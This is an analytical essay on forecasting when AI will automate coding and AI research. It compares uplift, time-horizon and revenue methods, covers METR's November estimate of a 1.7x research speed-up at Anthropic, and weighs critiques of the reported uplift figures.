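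| Each doubling takes | Uplift from 2x to 20x | Horizon from a week to 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% less time than the last | 18 months | 29 months |
| The same time | 21 months | 50 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 25 months | 93 months |

Small changes in the growth rate have less time to build up over four doublings than over twelve. However, researchers have measured the doubling time of horizons fairly well and that of uplift poorly. The difficulty with using horizons is that the level to forecast is very uncertain, whereas it is clearer for uplift.

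The starting point is uncertain in both cases. Redwood Research estimated a 20-fold gap between horizons on easily verified software tasks and on METR's suite, and considered a gap of well over 100-fold plausible. A 20-fold gap equals 4.3 doublings, or 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

In an online discussion of Kwa's note, Lifland doubted that uplift measurements would give much tighter intervals, because there was very little evidence about how large uplift was or what trend it followed. He found it easier to believe that uplift could do as well as horizons or slightly better. Kwa and Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026.

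Kwa replied with what he called a backtest, the calculation that implies a 9.5-month doubling time for excess uplift. At that rate, AI would do 95% of the work by the time its horizon reached 14 years, far short of 125 years, so automation was already rising too steeply to fit the model's latest dates. He expected this to rule out dates after about 2045.

In Kwa's model, 95% automation means an uplift of 20x, which is also Kokotajlo's threshold, so the backtest gives a date in the same way as the August forecast. Starting from 1.6x in January 2026, uplift reaches 20x around the end of 2029. With Lifland's corrected 1.8x and the corresponding 7.2-month doubling time, it reaches 20x in September 2028.

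Calling this a "backtest" is an overstatement, because it relies on two unmeasured uplift figures, one guessed by Kwa and the other taken from the AI Futures Project's own model. It is a fair argument against 2049, but it can't show that uplift is a better predictor than time horizon, because it contains no forecast that can be compared with an outcome.

By August the AI Futures Project had largely adopted Kwa's view and gave uplift the most weight of its three methods, with Kokotajlo giving it about half. Lifland and colleagues argued that it was clearer what level of uplift corresponded to Automated Coder than what time horizon did, and that uplift's growth looked closer to exponential. They still thought horizons were easier to measure. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the full title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so that advantage may be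 shrinking.

### Three methods with similar answers

The third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extended that trend to the revenue it would expect a company with Automated Coder to have. Readers of the project's post trusted this method least. Pilot projects and financing deals can raise revenue without any gain in capability, and competition can hold revenue down while capability rises.

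Kokotajlo was struck that his forecasts from uplift, time horizon and revenue all gave basically the same date "independently", and this made him somewhat more confident. He said he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results, and hadn't done the arithmetic in his head.

The three methods are less independent than that suggests, because the same person chose the parameters for all of them and each requires a guess about what the world will look like when Automated Coder arrives. Someone who feels it is about two years away can easily make three guesses that fit, without calculating anything, and the group acknowledged this risk of bias.

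The methods also all rely on the AI Futures Model. Each one estimates the capability needed for Automated Coder, and the model then calculates when AI will reach it. In August the model used a current pace of 15 index points a year. If that figure was too low, all three dates were too late, however closely they agreed.

Suppose each method's date has a standard error of 12 months. The average of the three dates would have a standard error of 7 months if the errors were independent, but 11 months if they had a correlation of 0.8, in which case the second and third methods would add almost nothing. The disagreement between forecasters also suggests that the extra methods add little. Kokotajlo's three methods gave him nearly the same date, but the three forecasters' final medians are more than two years apart, so who chose the parameters seems to have mattered more than which method they used.

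Kokotajlo found further support in a comparison of actual progress with the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Progress had been about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would put Automated Coder in mid-2027. But that percentage is an average of many measures, and uplift had progressed much more slowly than most of the others, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

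### Can a speed-up show that AI works alone?

A reader of the August post questioned the whole approach, arguing that AI assistance only multiplies what programmers produce, so with no programmers the output is zero however large the multiplier. The reader concluded that evidence that AI can work without programmers should count for much more than evidence that it speeds them up.

A reply in the same discussion argued that AI is continuously taking over more of the coding, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing everything. The reader was only partly persuaded, because a programmer who plans a component and hands it to an AI is doing something different from a manager who asks for a feature. The reader also wondered where a company without programmers would find managers who understand code.

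The definition of Automated Coder compares what a company would lose without AI with what it would lose without its engineers. Uplift measures only the first loss. At an uplift of 20x, a company that gave up AI would keep one twentieth of its coding output. It should prefer to lose the engineers if AI could deliver more than that twentieth without them.

In Kwa's formula, a 20x uplift means that people still do 5% of the original work. If AI can do that 5% badly or slowly, or if managers can do it, the company may be ready to lay off its engineers well before 20x. If AI can't do it at all and only the engineers can, the company can't lay them off at any uplift. The AI Futures Project's 105% ceiling rules out this second case by assumption, and the uplift data don't test that assumption.

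The reader later decided that the objection could mean the 32x threshold is too high or too low, since managers might turn to AI instead of employees well before uplift reaches it, or top programmers might go far past it before any manager does. The reader suggested more direct measures, such as the coding experience of staff at small companies that successfully ship software. Nobody appears to have collected such data, but it would be a useful check on the threshold.

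### The November update

METR's investigation at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to estimate in November that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

The update concentrates on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They compared several methods:

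| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
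| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The labour-uplift extrapolation is closest to the August method. It gives the latest date and moved the least. According to the reader who quoted the website, the full model's uplift-based median for this milestone had been November 2028 with Kokotajlo's August parameters. The rest of the shift towards 2027 came mainly from evidence about the pace of research.

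Lifland and colleagues note that this extrapolation leaves out the effect of automation on future progress, that an exponential may be too conservative, and that the self-reports may be too high. The reported numbers are hard to reconcile with the August threshold. If uplift at Anthropic is already 12x and excess uplift doubles every 3.7 months, as it did between the April and November reports, uplift passes 20x in about three months. Kokotajlo's August figures imply that Anthropic would then be willing to give up its human software engineers in early 2027. Either that forecast is right, or staff who report 12x are not using the model's definition of uplift.

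### What the miss means for the doubling time

A single measurement can't show that uplift is doubling faster than Kokotajlo assumed, because a higher starting point would explain the result equally well.

Under the simple model, uplift would have risen from 2x to 2.5x by November 10. Even if that uplift applied to all research work and not just coding, overall progress would be only 1.43 times as fast by Redwood Research's formula. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take a labour uplift of about 3.7x. The next table shows two ways this could happen.

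| Explanation | Uplift in August | Doubling time | Uplift reaches 20x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original forecast | 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift grew faster | 2x | 2 months | April 2027 |
| Uplift was already higher | 2.8x | 5 months | January 2028 |

The two explanations fit the November figure equally well but give dates nearly nine months apart. To help choose between them, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that also matched an earlier measurement, a 1.2x speed-up in May. This moved the predicted dates later, because growth since May was slower than in most of the runs chosen to match only the November figure.

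Those two figures would give a doubling time of 2.8 months for excess labour uplift, again using Redwood Research's formula. The doubling time would be 1.9 months if the May speed-up was 1.1x, and 4.1 months if it was 1.3x. METR's own estimate for the autumn is far less certain than that range, so the new evidence has the same weakness as the surveys.

A third possibility is that capability grew faster than expected and uplift rose with it. At the assumed 15 index points a year, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time corresponds to 6.25 points per doubling. At the 29 points a year that METR found, 6.25 points take only 2.6 months. The August model could then have had the correct relationship between capability and uplift but the wrong timing. Lifland and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, since they infer that each index point has recently been adding more to the research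 speed-up than before.

The faster progress may also have causes other than more productive staff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that progress sped up partly because it became easier, for instance because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) worked so well. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should be more willing to accept this explanation, since the acceleration must have some cause. A revised version leaves open whether the surprise was in coding uplift, AI's ability to do research, or something else.

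Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, attributes part of the 1.7x to extra computing power for experiments. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling the usual growth of that computing power would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Some of the 1.7x may therefore come from the chips that faster researchers need rather than from their speed.

Tadepalli also thinks that the 12x uplift Anthropic's staff reported is implausible. It comes from informal polls that they answered with emoji in the company's chat. Even a serial uplift of 7x, equivalent to the same researchers working seven times as fast, would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both claims. The percentages follow from Redwood Research's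 exponents if a sevenfold increase in speed achieves as much as having 49 times as many people.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that is a serial uplift of about 1.3x. This question is much better than asking for a multiple, because people have to think about what they would sacrifice, and it is close to the definition of Automated Coder.

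However, the comparison is with an older AI model, not with working by hand. If GPT-5.2 already gave an uplift of 1.6x, the newer AI would give about 2.1x. Excess uplift would still have risen from 0.6 to about 1.1, less than one doubling. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less than Anthropic's, so their answers alone can't refute the 12x, but they make it harder to take literally.

Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from the METR investigation. If AI already speeds researchers up about tenfold, and better AI speeds them up further, the acceleration should compound, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a position in between, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are making updates they should have made months ago, and warns that small changes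 in an exponential growth rate can greatly change the date.

How far the forecast missed is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were only 1.3x. If 80% of that gain came from AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24x, which is below what the simple August model implies when its uplift applies to all research work. At 3x, the top of METR's range, the AI-driven speed-up would be 2.6x, and no plausible starting uplift would make the five-month doubling time consistent with it.
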